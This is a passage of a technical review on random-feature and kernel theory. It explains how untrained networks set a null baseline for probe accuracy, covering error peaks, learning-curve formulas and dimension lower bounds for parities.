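Because cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b), the inner product z(x)·z(y) is the average of cos(ω·(x − y)) over the sampled frequencies. By Bochner's theorem, the mean of this cosine over the distribution p is k(x, y), if the kernel is scaled so that k(x, x) = 1. The inner product is therefore an unbiased estimate of the kernel that improves as m grows.

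Each cosine lies between −1 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the error for any one pair of inputs:

probability of an error of ε or more ≤ 2 exp(−mε²/2) = 2 exp(−Dε²/4).

About 1,060 frequencies (2,120 features) are enough for a 99% chance of an error below 0.1, whatever the input dimension d. Typical errors are smaller. For two distant inputs, the error's standard deviation with D features is about 1/√D, so using four times as many features halves it.

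Rahimi and Recht also bounded the error for all pairs of inputs in a region at once. If R is the region's diameter and σ² is the mean squared length of the frequency vectors, the number of features needed is of the order

(d/ε²) log(σR/ε).

With the Gaussian kernel, d = 10 and R = 10, their bound requires about 104,000 frequencies for the same accuracy and confidence. This number grows roughly in proportion to d, whereas the width in the separation theorem of Ghosal and colleagues grows exponentially. But the two guarantees differ in kind, because a good approximation to a smooth kernel does not ensure that a hyperplane can separate two particular classes.

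In Rahimi and Recht's tests, ridge regression on cosine features with 500 random frequencies, trained on 32,000 census records, misclassified 14.9% of test cases and took 9 seconds. An exact kernel classifier took 7 minutes and misclassified 15.1%. On a forest-cover dataset with 522,000 examples, however, 5,000 frequencies gave an error of 11.6%, compared with 2.2% for the exact method. Rahimi and Recht also tested random features that divide the input space with randomly shifted grids of random resolution and record which cell an input falls into. Fifty such grids matched the exact method's 2.2% error. They attribute the difference to smooth cosines being suited to interpolation, whereas classifying the forest data benefits from memorizing local detail, which the cells preserve. Although random features are drawn without using the labels, their form still makes some labels easier to predict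 than others.

### The random kitchen sinks theorem

The following year the same two researchers extended the analysis from cosines to any bounded random units in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*. Let φ(x; w) be a unit with parameters w and outputs between −1 and 1, and let p(w) be the distribution from which its parameters come. The theorem covers functions of the form

f(x) = ∫ α(w) φ(x; w) dw, with |α(w)| ≤ C p(w) for every w.

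Here α(w) is the weight in f of the unit with parameters w. The condition limits the weight on units that p rarely produces. The smallest C that satisfies it is the largest value of |α(w)|/p(w). This is a norm of f, and it measures how hard f is to approximate with this kind of random feature. With cosine units, C is large if f has strong high frequencies that p rarely samples. For some simple functions, C is infinite or grows exponentially with d, as a later section describes.

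The probe draws D units and fits their weights to N examples, keeping every weight between −C/D and C/D. With probability at least 1 − 2δ over the examples and the random units, its expected loss on new examples exceeds the lowest loss of any function in the class by at most a constant times

(1/√N + 1/√D) × L C √log(1/δ),

where L is the steepest slope of the loss function.

The term in D comes from an averaging argument. Give the unit with parameters w a weight of α(w)/(D p(w)). The weighted sum is then an average of D independent functions whose mean is f and whose size is at most C. Such an average has a root-mean-square error of at most

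(C/√D) (1 + √(2 log(1/δ))).

For an error of 0.1 with 99% confidence, this requires about 1,600 units if C = 1 and about 160,000 if C = 10. *Ridge Kernel Averaging and Uniform Approximation* (2025) obtains the same rate for random networks, a mean squared error of order 1/D.

The term in N depends on how well the probe could fit random labels. If every weight is at most C/D in size, the average correlation between N coin-toss labels and the best-fitting outputs is at most C/√N, however many units there are. To fit every possible labelling of 1,000 examples by +1 and −1 exactly, the probe would therefore need a C of at least √1,000, or about 32. Cover's count put no limit on the weights, but when they are limited, extra random units do not make it easier to fit noise, and good training performance becomes evidence of good performance on new examples.

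The averaging argument also applies to only one function at a time. For any function chosen independently of the random weights, most draws of D units approximate it this well, but no single draw does so for every function in the class. A researcher who probes an untrained network for tense meets the independence condition, because the tense labels existed before the weights were drawn.

The theorem gives the rates at which the error falls, but little information about a typical probe's score. For the hinge loss with D = 768, N = 1,000, C = 1 and δ = 1%, the constants from the proof guarantee a loss within 0.62 of the best in the class. A probe that always outputs zero has a loss of 1. For C = 2, the bound on the gap from the best loss exceeds 1, so the guarantee is no better than always outputting zero.

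The method did far better than that in experiments. Rahimi and Recht compared random decision stumps, which only check whether one coordinate exceeds a threshold, with AdaBoost, which chooses each stump carefully. They used census, human activity and network intrusion data. The random version needed more stumps to reach a similar accuracy, but reached it between ten and a thousand times faster. Rahimi and Recht left out the limit on the weights because they found that the largest fitted weight shrank anyway as D grew.

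Yehudai and Shamir (2019) proved in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* that random features can learn low-degree polynomials with bounded coefficients, if the activation function is analytic and its Taylor series contains the matching terms. For a fixed degree, the number of units in their theorem grows as a power of the input dimension d, but the exponent rises steeply with the degree.

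### Random compression

"Random projection" can also mean something quite different, a random linear map into fewer dimensions. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that such a map can preserve the distances within a set of points. As Lopez-Paz and Duvenaud (2013), in *Random Projections*, state the lemma, every pair of points x₁ and x₂ and their images y₁ and y₂ satisfy

(1 − ε)‖x₁ − x₂‖² ≤ ‖y₁ − y₂‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x₁ − x₂‖².

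Their illustration maps 40,500 dimensions to 1,000. The number of dimensions needed depends on ε and on the logarithm of the number of points, but not on the original dimension. By a standard version of the lemma, 768 dimensions are enough to keep all squared distances among 1,000 points within 30% of their original values.

This kind of compression is linear, so it can't make a label linearly decodable if it wasn't already. A label that was already decodable stays decodable if the gap between the classes is wide enough to survive the distortion. Random Fourier features pass the input through a nonlinear function and replace the original distances with kernel similarities, so they can make labels such as XOR linearly decodable.

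An untrained layer both preserves information from its input and expands it into random features, because it multiplies the input by a random matrix and then applies a nonlinearity. Preservation alone may therefore explain why a probe on an untrained network recovers something already readable from the input, such as the site of Rahbar's brain scans. Random expansion explains cases where the probe on the network beats the same probe on the input, as in the MNIST result.

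### The error peak when D is close to N

A least-squares probe without a penalty on its weights does worst when it has about as many features as examples. Suppose that the labels contain noise of variance σ², which no function of the input can predict. Holzmüller proved that fitting this noise adds an expected squared error on new examples of at least

σ² D/(N + 1 − D) if D ≤ N, and σ² N/(D + 1 − N) if D ≥ N.

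| Examples N, with D = 768 | Least added error, in units of σ² |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.35 |
| 400 | 1.1 |
| 700 | 10 |
| 768 | 768 |
| 850 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.62 |
| 7,680 | 0.11 |

When N is much larger than D, the probe cannot fit every error in the labels, so the errors largely average out. When D = N, one weight vector fits the training labels exactly, including their noise. The feature vectors usually vary very little in some directions, and fitting the noise along those directions requires huge weights, like the weight of 2,000 in the XOR example. When D is much larger than N, many weight vectors fit exactly, and the pseudoinverse gives a small one.

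The bound applies to both trained and random features as long as the feature matrix has full rank, so better features can't remove the peak. For normally distributed features, Holzmüller gives exact values, and the expected error is infinite when D and N differ by at most one.

Test error can peak even when the labels have no noise. Aguirre-López, Franz and Pastore (2024), in *Random features and polynomial rules*, fitted a readout on D = 10,000 random units to inputs of dimension d = 30, with almost no penalty on the weights. The label was the sign of a random quadratic polynomial of the input. The test error fell once the number of training examples, N, was of the order of 30, as the readout learned the linear part of the polynomial, and again when N was of the order of 30²/2, as it learned the quadratic part. It then rose to a peak near N = 10,000. Parts of the random units' outputs that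 the readout can't yet use act as noise, and the readout overfits them when N is near D.

The peak can substantially lower a probe's score. Suppose noise makes up 10% of a label's variance, so the best possible R² is 0.9. A least-squares probe with 768 features and 1,000 examples then has an expected R² of at most about 0.57, even if the label is otherwise a linear function of the features. A low score may therefore reflect the number of examples chosen. Noise would add less error with 400 examples than with 700, so collecting more data could make the probe worse.

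The peak can also distort a comparison between networks. Units that are always off, or that duplicate other units, don't count towards D. If a trained layer's features span 400 dimensions and an untrained copy's span 768, then with 800 examples the bound on the added error is about 1.0σ² for the trained layer and 23σ² for the untrained one. A researcher could easily mistake this difference for something the network had learned. The same problem arises when comparing layers of different widths.

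A ridge penalty chosen on held-out data can flatten the peak by keeping the probe from using very large weights. Aguirre-López and colleagues found that the peak's height depends on the strength of this penalty. A classifier fitted by cross-entropy only has to put each example on the correct side of its boundary, so its threshold is not at D = N. With random labels, it can often separate up to about N = 2D examples, and it also needs a penalty or early stopping to keep its weights from growing without limit.

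## The kernel at initialization as a baseline for probe accuracy

The random kitchen sinks theorem bounds a probe's error, but at ordinary sizes the bound is too loose to predict what an untrained network should score. Later theory predicts the average error rather than the worst case, often to within a few percent. Calculating this average requires the number of examples, the penalty on the probe's weights, the label, and the *kernel at initialization*. This kernel measures the similarity between two inputs by the inner product of their activations in a network with random weights, either in the limit of infinite width or averaged over many draws of the weights.

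### One random ReLU layer

Take two inputs x and y of length 1, with an angle θ between them, and a unit that computes ReLU(w·x) with normally distributed weights w. The kernel is twice the average product of the unit's two outputs,

k(x, y) = 2 × average over w of ReLU(w·x) ReLU(w·y),

where the factor of 2 makes k(x, x) = 1.

Only the part of w that lies in the plane of x and y affects the outputs. In that plane, w points in a uniformly random direction, and its squared length averages 2. Let φ be its angle from x. The unit is on for both inputs only when w lies within 90 degrees of each, which is an arc of width π − θ. On this arc the product of the outputs is the squared length times cos φ cos(φ − θ). Averaging over all directions gives

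k(x, y) = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π.

The value is 1 for identical inputs, 1/π (about 0.32) for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones.

With ρ = cos θ, the same formula is a power series:

k = 1/π + ρ/2 + ρ²/(2π) + ρ⁴/(24π) + …

Since ρ is the inner product of x and y, ρ² is the inner product of two longer vectors, one containing all pairwise products of x's coordinates and the other all pairwise products of y's. Higher powers correspond to products of more coordinates. Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2017) calculated in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks* that the constant, linear and quadratic coefficients add up to 0.977 out of 1. Nearly all of the variation in a random ReLU layer therefore comes from very simple functions.

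If the units of a random ReLU layer have no bias terms, the kernel has no cubic term, because ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, where z is linear in the inputs and |z| stays the same when every input changes sign. A product of three different plus-or-minus-one inputs does change sign, so |z| has no such component, and neither does the linear part. A probe on this one layer therefore cannot learn such a product at any width.

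### Deeper networks

Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the calculation to many layers. Before its nonlinearity, each unit in a wide random layer adds up many independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem its value is approximately normally distributed. Its values on two inputs are jointly normal, with a covariance that depends only on the previous layer. If K_l(x, y) is this covariance after l nonlinear layers, then

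K₀(x, y) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x·y)/d,

K_l(x, y) = σ_b² + σ_w² × average of f(u) f(v).

Here f is the nonlinearity, and u and v are jointly normal with variances K_{l−1}(x, x) and K_{l−1}(y, y) and covariance K_{l−1}(x, y). The constants have variance σ_b², and each weight has variance σ_w² divided by the number of inputs to the layer. One can calculate the average exactly for ReLU and numerically for other functions. The review *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) cites proofs of similar limits for convolutional and attention networks.

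For ReLU without constants, the recursion applies the angle formula repeatedly, using each layer's correlation as cos θ in the next. Two perpendicular inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two, 0.60 after three and 0.87 after ten. The second layer also adds the missing cubic term, with a coefficient of about 0.03, because it multiplies linear and quadratic functions from the first layer.

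Daniely and colleagues proved that a finite random network approximates its kernel when it is wide enough. For a ReLU network of depth ℓ, the inner product of the activations on two given inputs is probably within ε of the kernel's value if the width is on the order of ℓ²/ε², times a logarithmic factor.

Daniely and colleagues also determined what a random deep network can express when only its last layer is adjustable. Each kernel has a norm on functions. Like C in the random kitchen sinks theorem, this norm is small when small weights on the features produce the function. For any function with norm at most R, a sufficiently wide ReLU network has a readout that comes within ε of the function's expected loss, using weights with norm at most √2 R. The converse also holds, so a readout with limited weights can do roughly what the kernel can do and no more. However, the width in this theorem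 grows as R⁴/ε⁴, a factor of 100 million when R = 10 and ε = 0.1. Daniely and colleagues call the growth "rather large" and leave open whether it is necessary.

Their example of a convolutional network shows how much the wiring matters before training. Suppose there are n binary inputs and R is slightly larger than n. With one fully connected layer, the functions with norm at most R include products of two inputs but no product of three or more, whatever the nonlinearity. If a convolutional layer first combines small windows of neighbouring inputs, the same limit allows any yes-or-no function of a window whose output stays the same when all the signs flip, and even sums of n such functions. A probe can therefore learn labels that depend on local patterns more easily from a random convolutional network than from a random fully connected one.

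### Eigenmodes

To predict a score, we need to know how strongly the activations represent the label. A kernel splits into orthogonal functions φ_i, its *eigenmodes*, which satisfy

average over y of k(x, y) φ_i(y) = η_i φ_i(x).

The eigenvalue η_i is the mean square of the activations along the direction that computes φ_i. If η_i is large, a probe can read φ_i with small weights.

The XOR square has four eigenmodes: the constant, x₁, x₂ and the product x₁x₂. With inputs scaled to length 1, the kernel is 1 between a corner and itself, 1/π between neighbours and 0 between opposite corners. Averaging these values, with a minus sign for the neighbours because x₁x₂ changes sign there, gives XOR an eigenvalue of (1 − 1/π − 1/π + 0)/4, or 0.09. The same calculation gives 0.25 for each coordinate and 0.41 for the constant. One random ReLU layer therefore represents XOR, but its eigenvalue is about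 a third of a single coordinate's.

For real data, researchers usually compute the eigenmodes numerically from the kernel's values on a large sample. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, found a shortcut for fully connected networks. The eigenmodes are approximately polynomials in the data's principal components (the uncorrelated directions, ordered by variance), and

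η ≈ c_m × the product of the variances of the m components that the mode multiplies,

counting repeated components each time. The constant c_m depends on the kernel. For images, where a few components have most of the variance, the product of two strong components can have a larger eigenvalue than one weak component alone. A probe may therefore learn some quadratic functions of an image before some linear ones.

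Karkada and colleagues used the data's covariance and a polynomial expansion of the label to predict the test error of kernel regression on three image datasets, including ImageNet. The approximation requires c_m to fall quickly as the degree increases and the data to be roughly Gaussian. It was less accurate for MNIST and tabular data, whose components are further from Gaussian.

### The learning-curve formula

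Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived the average test error for any kernel, label and number of examples. They used the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous but has a good record. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, derived an equivalent formula more simply. They gave each eigenmode a *learnability* between 0 and 1,

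L_i = η_i / (η_i + κ),

where κ is the positive number that solves

N = Σ L_i + λ/κ,

and λ is the ridge penalty. The expected squared error on new examples is then

N / (N − Σ L_i²) × (Σ (1 − L_i)² v_i² + σ²).

Here v_i² is the label's variance in mode i, and σ² is the noise variance. If the label's total variance is 1, the expected R² is 1 minus this error.

The number κ acts as a soft threshold on the eigenvalues, and it falls as examples are added. The probe has mostly learned the modes with eigenvalues well above κ and has learned little of those well below it. Canatar and colleagues call this order of learning *spectral bias*. The fraction at the front of the error formula is the factor by which overfitting increases the error. It multiplies the unlearned part of the label as well as the noise, because any part of the label that the probe cannot yet represent has the same effect on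 the fit as noise.

A label is easy for a network if most of its variance lies in modes with large eigenvalues. Canatar and colleagues measure this *task-model alignment* by ranking the modes by eigenvalue and computing

C(m) = the share of the label's variance in the top m modes.

For the same data and kernel, if one label has a higher C(m) than another at every m, it has a lower relative error at every N.

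They tested the idea on two pairs of MNIST digits, 0/1 and 8/9. The kernel's eigenvalues were very similar for the two pairs, but C(m) rose faster for telling 0 from 1, and the error on that task also fell faster, in close agreement with the formula. They used the *neural tangent kernel*, which describes training all the layers of a very wide network. When only the last layer is trained, as with a probe, the same formula applies, but with the kernel at initialization.

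### A fixed budget of learnability

Simon, Dickens and colleagues define the learnability of a label f with mean square 1 as the average product of f and the function that the regression learns when f is the label. They proved a conservation law: the learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal functions add up to exactly N without a ridge penalty, and to less than N with one.

The proof uses the fact that the fitted function depends linearly on the label. Without a penalty, the map from label to fitted function is a projection onto an N-dimensional space, with one dimension for each example. The learnabilities are the diagonal entries of this map, and they sum to N because the diagonal entries of any projection sum to its dimension. Unlike the error formula, this law is exact for every training set. A different architecture can change how the total is divided among the modes but cannot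 increase it.

Suppose the input consists of 20 independent coin tosses, coded as +1 or −1, and the probe has 500 labelled examples. On such inputs, the eigenmodes of a fully connected network's kernel are the products of distinct inputs:

| Degree | Number of modes |
|---|---|
| 0 (the constant) | 1 |
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 190 |
| 3 | 1,140 |
| 4 | 4,845 |

The constant, linear and pairwise modes take up at most 211 units of the budget, which leaves 289 once the probe has fully learned them. Even if all 289 went to the three-way modes, each would have a learnability of only about a quarter. Since the squared error is at least (1 − L)², the R² for a single three-way product would be at most 0.44. If we assume only that learnability never rises with degree, the limit is weaker, because all 1,351 modes up to degree three could share the budget equally, each with a learnability of 0.37. The same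 law implies that the product of all the inputs is exponentially hard to learn.

### From the formula to a score

For one random ReLU layer without bias terms on these 20 inputs, the eigenvalues are 0.025 for each input, about 0.0008 for each pairwise product, zero for each three-way product and about 0.0000025 for each four-way product. Solving for κ with N = 500 and no penalty gives a learnability of 0.998 for each input and 0.93 for each pairwise product.

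Suppose that 70% of a label's variance comes from single inputs, 20% from pairwise products and 10% from three-way products, with no noise. The formula then predicts an R² of 0.83. No amount of data could raise it above 0.9, because this layer cannot represent the three-way products.

Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, extended the formula to a finite number of random features. With D features, the total learnability is at most the smaller of N and D. They compared their predictions with the errors of ridge regression on random ReLU features of CIFAR-10 images, using 256 training examples and various values of D, and found excellent agreement. That experiment is close to probing an untrained network with one hidden layer. For the 20 binary inputs, the formulas give the following values of R²:

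| Features | No penalty | Best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 raw inputs | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 768 random ReLU units | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Infinitely many random ReLU units | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Without a penalty, the 768-unit layer does worse than the raw inputs because D is too close to N, as it was at the error peak in the previous section. A well-chosen penalty makes the layer perform almost the same as an infinitely wide one.

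### Using the kernel as a null model

A null model predicts what a researcher would observe if the effect of interest were absent. Here the effect is that training made a label easier to decode. The null model's score comes from a few steps:

1. Find the kernel for the architecture and for the weight distribution from which training started, using the recursion or by sampling random networks.
2. Compute the kernel between the probe's own examples.
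3. Run kernel ridge regression with the same labels, the same training and test examples and the same method of choosing the penalty as for the trained network's probe.
4. Subtract this score from the trained network's score.

The third step gives the baseline directly, without eigenmodes. The learning-curve formula helps predict how the baseline would change with more examples or a different label.

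When the kernel has no convenient recursion, one can estimate it by averaging the inner products of activations over M random networks with D units each. According to *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020), the estimate's error is on the order of 1/√(MD), which is about 1% for ten networks with 768 units each.

If the trained network in the example scored 0.95 with the best penalty, its score would be 0.10 higher than that of infinitely many random units. Because 0.95 is above the limit of 0.9, the network's activations would have to contain some of the three-way part, which one random layer without constants cannot supply. A score of 0.85 looks impressive, but it would only match the random units, so it would give no evidence that training had helped.

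Accuracy above the baseline doesn't by itself show that the network learned something about the label. Training may have enlarged the activations, so that a fixed ridge penalty constrains the probe less. It could also have reduced the number of dimensions the activations span, which moves the probe away from the error peak. Choosing the penalty separately for each network removes the first problem and reduces the second.

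The size of the excess also depends on the number of examples. For a single pairwise product of the 20 inputs, the formula without a penalty gives the random layer an expected R² of 0.27 with 100 examples and 0.99 with 500. If a trained network computed this product in one strongly responding unit, so that a probe scored close to 1 in both cases, the excess would be about 0.7 with 100 examples and almost zero with 500. When the baseline is near its maximum, a researcher can learn more by repeating the comparison with fewer examples.

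A baseline this high is realistic. Lee, Bahri and colleagues found that the best kernel predictors on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were competitive with fully connected networks trained in the usual way, and often better. For such a network, the excess over the baseline could be zero or negative even on the task it learned in training.

The formula predicts squared error, but many probes are classifiers scored by accuracy. In *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning*, Schröder, Cui and colleagues proved an error formula for ridge regression on deep random networks when the label comes from a network with the same hidden layers. For other labels and other convex losses, including the cross-entropy used to train most probes, they conjectured formulas that agreed with their simulations. For a classifier, it is simpler to measure the baseline accuracy by simulation.

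### What shifts the baseline

The baseline from an untrained network can depend on the scale of its random weights. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight multiplies all activations in a layer by the same factor, which doesn't change their correlations and only weakens a fixed ridge penalty. Tanh flattens out for large inputs, so the scale changes its kernel by more than a constant factor. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) describe two phases, separated by a critical line that depends on σ_w² and σ_b². In the ordered phase, any two inputs become more alike from layer to layer. In the chaotic phase, even nearly identical inputs become less alike until their correlation settles at a lower value. Deep in either phase, the activations retain little of the similarity structure that a probe needs. This structure disappears most slowly near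 the critical line.

Depth can help a probe, because a second ReLU layer makes three-way products available, but many layers make all inputs look alike. Daniely and colleagues proved that, for any normalized nonlinear activation, repeating fully connected layers sends the similarity of every pair of inputs towards the same constant, unless the two are identical or opposite. The differences between inputs don't vanish at any finite depth, but they become so small that a probe needs large weights to read them, and a ridge penalty shrinks those weights.

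Schröder and colleagues describe the effect of depth as implicit regularization. When the number of examples, the input dimension d and the layer widths are all of similar size, each random layer behaves statistically like a linear map plus noise, so adding random layers mostly adds noise. The linear behavior fits the learnability budget, since a number of examples proportional to d is enough to learn the d linear modes but not the roughly d²/2 pairwise ones.

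In some practical cases, the details of the architecture make little difference. *Deep Learning for BioImaging* (2026) tested untrained vision transformers on a benchmark of microscope images. The benchmark measures how many known biological relationships the image features recover, not probe accuracy. The mean score was 0.19 or 0.20 for each of four network sizes, four depths at which the features were read, and two ways of pooling them into one vector. Only the largest image patches, 32 pixels wide, lowered it noticeably, to 0.17. Pooling can matter much more for labels that depend on position, because averaging over an image discards each pattern's location.

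### Is an infinitely wide network the right comparison?

The kernel describes a network with infinitely many units, so an untrained network of finite width may score lower. In the example, the finite network scores 0.62 and the kernel scores 0.83. The finite network's score also varies with the draw of its weights. If a trained network with 768 units scored 0.75 without a penalty, it would clearly beat its untrained copy but fall short of the kernel, so comparing it only with the kernel would hide a real improvement.

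*Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (2024) finds that this difference vanishes once the number of features, D, is much larger than the number of examples, N, and that the number of features limits performance when D is much smaller than N. Simon, Karkada and colleagues showed that, under their formula for expected error, adding random features never increases the error if the penalty is optimal. With that penalty, the expected score of a probe on an untrained network therefore approaches the kernel's from below as the network gets wider. But many probes use about a thousand activations and several thousand examples, so D is smaller than N and the infinite-width limit is a poor estimate of the exact baseline.

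Researchers can still use a null model, even though the numbers in the objection are correct, because they can sample untrained copies of the network directly. This takes only modest compute, since the copies need no training. The copies have the same width, depth and normalization layers as the trained network, and probing several of them gives a spread of scores as well as an average, so researchers can run a significance test.

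Sampled untrained copies of the network make a better baseline than the kernel whenever there is enough compute to run them. The kernel helps explain their scores. If the copies predict one label well and another badly, the kernel's eigenmodes show whether the difference comes from the labels' degrees, the directions in which the data vary, or too few examples. Both methods depend on the distribution of the initial weights, so a baseline should use the network's actual initialization rather than a convenient substitute.

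## Functions that random features cannot efficiently represent

The learnability law in the previous section limits what a probe can learn from N examples. A similar law limits what it can learn from D features, however many examples it has. An untrained network of ordinary width therefore represents some labels very poorly, so a successful probe for one of them is much better evidence of training.

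### Counting dimensions

We define the inner product of two functions f and g as the average of f(x)g(x) over the inputs, and the squared length of f as the average of f(x)². Two functions are orthogonal if their inner product is zero. If a label has mean 0 and squared length 1, the highest R² that a linear probe on the features could reach, even with unlimited data, is the squared length of the label's projection onto the span of the features. We call this R² the share of the label that the features capture.

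For any M orthogonal labels of squared length 1, the captured shares add up to at most D. To prove this:

1. Every function that the probe can compute lies in the span of the features, which has at most D dimensions. Choose orthogonal functions u₁, u₂, … of length 1 that span it.
2. The captured share of a label φᵢ is the sum over k of ⟨uₖ, φᵢ⟩².
3. Add up the shares of all M labels and swap the order of the two sums. For each k, the sum over i of ⟨uₖ, φᵢ⟩² is the squared length of uₖ's projection onto the span of the labels. A projection is never longer than the original, so this is at most 1.
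4. There are at most D values of k, so the total is at most D.

The average share is therefore at most D/M. *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (Hsu, 2025) gives a more general form of this proof that allows random features and nearly orthogonal labels, and traces the idea back at least to Andrew Barron's work in 1993. The proof holds for networks of any depth and probe weights of any size, as long as the features do not depend on the label.

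This limit can apply even to linear labels. Yehudai and Shamir considered D random linear units with d independent, normally distributed inputs. On average, the units capture D/d of any given linear label, so 384 units with 768 inputs capture half. Yehudai and Shamir proved that when D is at most d/2, the chance of capturing more than three quarters of the label is exponentially small in d.

### Parities of five inputs out of 30

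A *parity* is the product of a chosen set of inputs that are each +1 or −1. The two-input XOR label is the smallest interesting example. If the inputs are independent fair coin tosses, any two different parities are orthogonal, because multiplying them cancels the inputs they share and leaves the product of the others, which averages to zero.

There are 142,506 ways to choose five inputs out of 30. With 4,096 fixed features, the average captured share is at most 4,096/142,506, or 2.9%. An average share of 90% would require at least 128,000 features.

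*On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (2021) rules out, for symmetric features, the possibility that the 2.9% average includes a few parities that the features capture completely. In a fully connected layer with independent, identically distributed weights, reordering the inputs does not change the distribution of the features. Every five-input parity therefore has the same expected share, so the 2.9% limit applies to each one. A convolutional network lacks this symmetry, so it may capture parities of neighbouring inputs better, but it must then capture others less well.

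The same counting argument sets a minimum number of training examples for kernel methods. A kernel method combines N similarity functions, one for each training example, and these span at most N dimensions. Hsu shows that the method needs at least (1 − ε) × 142,506 examples to guarantee an expected squared error of ε on every five-input parity. This holds even if the researcher chooses the training inputs, as long as they choose all of them before seeing any labels.

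Yet a network can compute any one of these parities with very few units. If s is the sum of the five relevant inputs, their product is

ReLU(s+5) − 2 ReLU(s+3) + 2 ReLU(s+1) − 2 ReLU(s−1) + 2 ReLU(s−3) − 1.

As s goes from −5 to 5 in steps of 2, the result alternates between −1 and 1. Five units are enough if you know which inputs matter, but random units have to cover every possible choice of inputs at once.

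### Squared error and accuracy

These limits concern squared error, but researchers score many probes by accuracy. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, explain why comparable limits on accuracy are hard to prove. A proof that fixed features need more than polynomially many dimensions to classify such a family would show that some explicit function requires very large two-layer threshold circuits, which is a long-standing open problem in complexity theory. The best lower bound they cite for an explicit function of n bits grows only as about n^1.5.

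In principle, a probe could classify a parity well while capturing little of its variance, but its scores would have to be very uneven. If the score g(x) has the correct sign on every input, the share of variance it captures is at least (average of |g|)² / (average of g²). For normally distributed scores, this ratio is 2/π, or 0.64. A share of 2.9% requires the average size of the score to be at most 17% of its root-mean-square value. A few inputs would then have very large scores and most would have scores near zero, where small errors in the weights could change the predicted class. A probe trained on a few thousand examples is unlikely to find such a solution.

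### A single ReLU neuron

Yehudai and Shamir proved a limit for a label that seems much simpler than a parity, the output of a single ReLU neuron. The inputs are d independent standard normal variables and the label is ReLU(w\*·x + b\*), where w\* has length d³ and b\* is at most 6d⁴ + 1 in size. The features may be any functions of a random linear map of the input, as long as they are not exponentially large, so the result covers untrained fully connected networks of any depth. For a suitable b\*, if a weighted sum of the features comes within a squared error of 1/50, then with high probability

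D × (the largest weight in size) ≥ e^(cd) / (200 d⁴),

where c is a positive constant. Either the number of features or the weights must be exponentially large in d.

The proof uses a zigzag wave made of 6d² + 1 ReLU functions, a longer version of the formula for the five-input parity. Along a random direction in the input space, the wave oscillates so quickly that any function chosen in advance has an exponentially small correlation with it. The output of a probe with moderate weights and a moderate number of features is therefore nearly uncorrelated with the wave. Since the wave's mean square is at least 1/6, such a probe cannot approximate it. The wave is a sum of ReLU neurons with weights of at most 2, so if the features could approximate each of these neurons, they could also approximate the wave. They must therefore fail on at least one neuron.

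Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the condition on the weights was unnecessary, and Kamath and colleagues proved the conjecture. They count nearly uncorrelated functions, as in the argument for parities. Whatever the weights, a space of dimension D can capture exponentially many of these functions only if D is exponential in d.

This result is a serious objection to theories that explain the success of neural networks by treating them as random-feature models, because gradient-based training can learn a single neuron. It matters less for ordinary probe scores because of the scale of the label. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's weights and constant by d³ multiplies its output by d³. For a neuron whose weight vector has length 1, the theorem therefore rules out only squared errors of 1/(50d⁶) or less. With d = 50, that is about 10⁻¹², far below the error a probe needs to reach.

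As the previous section showed, a ReLU neuron without a constant term is close to a quadratic function, so a wide random layer can approximate it well. Neurons whose constant terms make them fire rarely are harder to approximate.

### The degree rule

On coin-toss inputs, every function is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of inputs. The function's *degree* is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any parity in the sum. With d inputs, there are about d^ℓ/ℓ! parities of degree ℓ, so each additional degree multiplies the number of possible targets by roughly d/ℓ.

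Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, turned this into a rule for individual labels. If d is large and the smaller of D and N lies well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), ridge regression on random features learns almost all of the label's components up to degree ℓ and almost nothing of the higher-degree ones. For example, if ℓ = 2 and 80% of a label's variance has degree two or less, R² will be close to 0.8. Increasing only the larger of D and N makes almost no difference.

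The rule holds for inputs spread evenly over a sphere or over all vectors with entries of plus or minus one. It also requires that the ridge penalty not be too large, that D and N be far enough apart to avoid the error peak, and that the activation function have components of every degree the probe learns under the rule. ReLU units with a fixed nonzero constant meet this last condition, but ReLU units without the constant have no components of odd degree 3 or higher.

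For d = 64, the relevant powers are 64, 4,096 and 262,144. A layer with D = 4,096 units sits exactly at d², on the boundary between two cases. With plenty of examples, such a layer should capture linear labels and miss almost all of the three-way products, but the rule doesn't settle what happens to pairwise products. The dimension count gives limits at this exact width:

| Degree | Number of parities of 64 inputs | Highest possible average share with 4,096 features |
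|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 100% |
| 2 | 2,016 | 100% |
| 3 | 41,664 | 9.8% |
| 4 | 635,376 | 0.64% |
| 5 | 7,624,512 | 0.05% |

If the layer fully captures the constant and the first two degrees, it has 2,015 dimensions left, and the limit for three-way products falls to 4.8%. In practice, the layer uses some of its capacity on higher degrees before it has fully captured the pairwise products. For ReLU units without constants and unlimited examples, the finite-feature formula from the previous section predicts an R² of about 0.89 for a pairwise product, zero for a three-way product and 0.002 for a four-way product.

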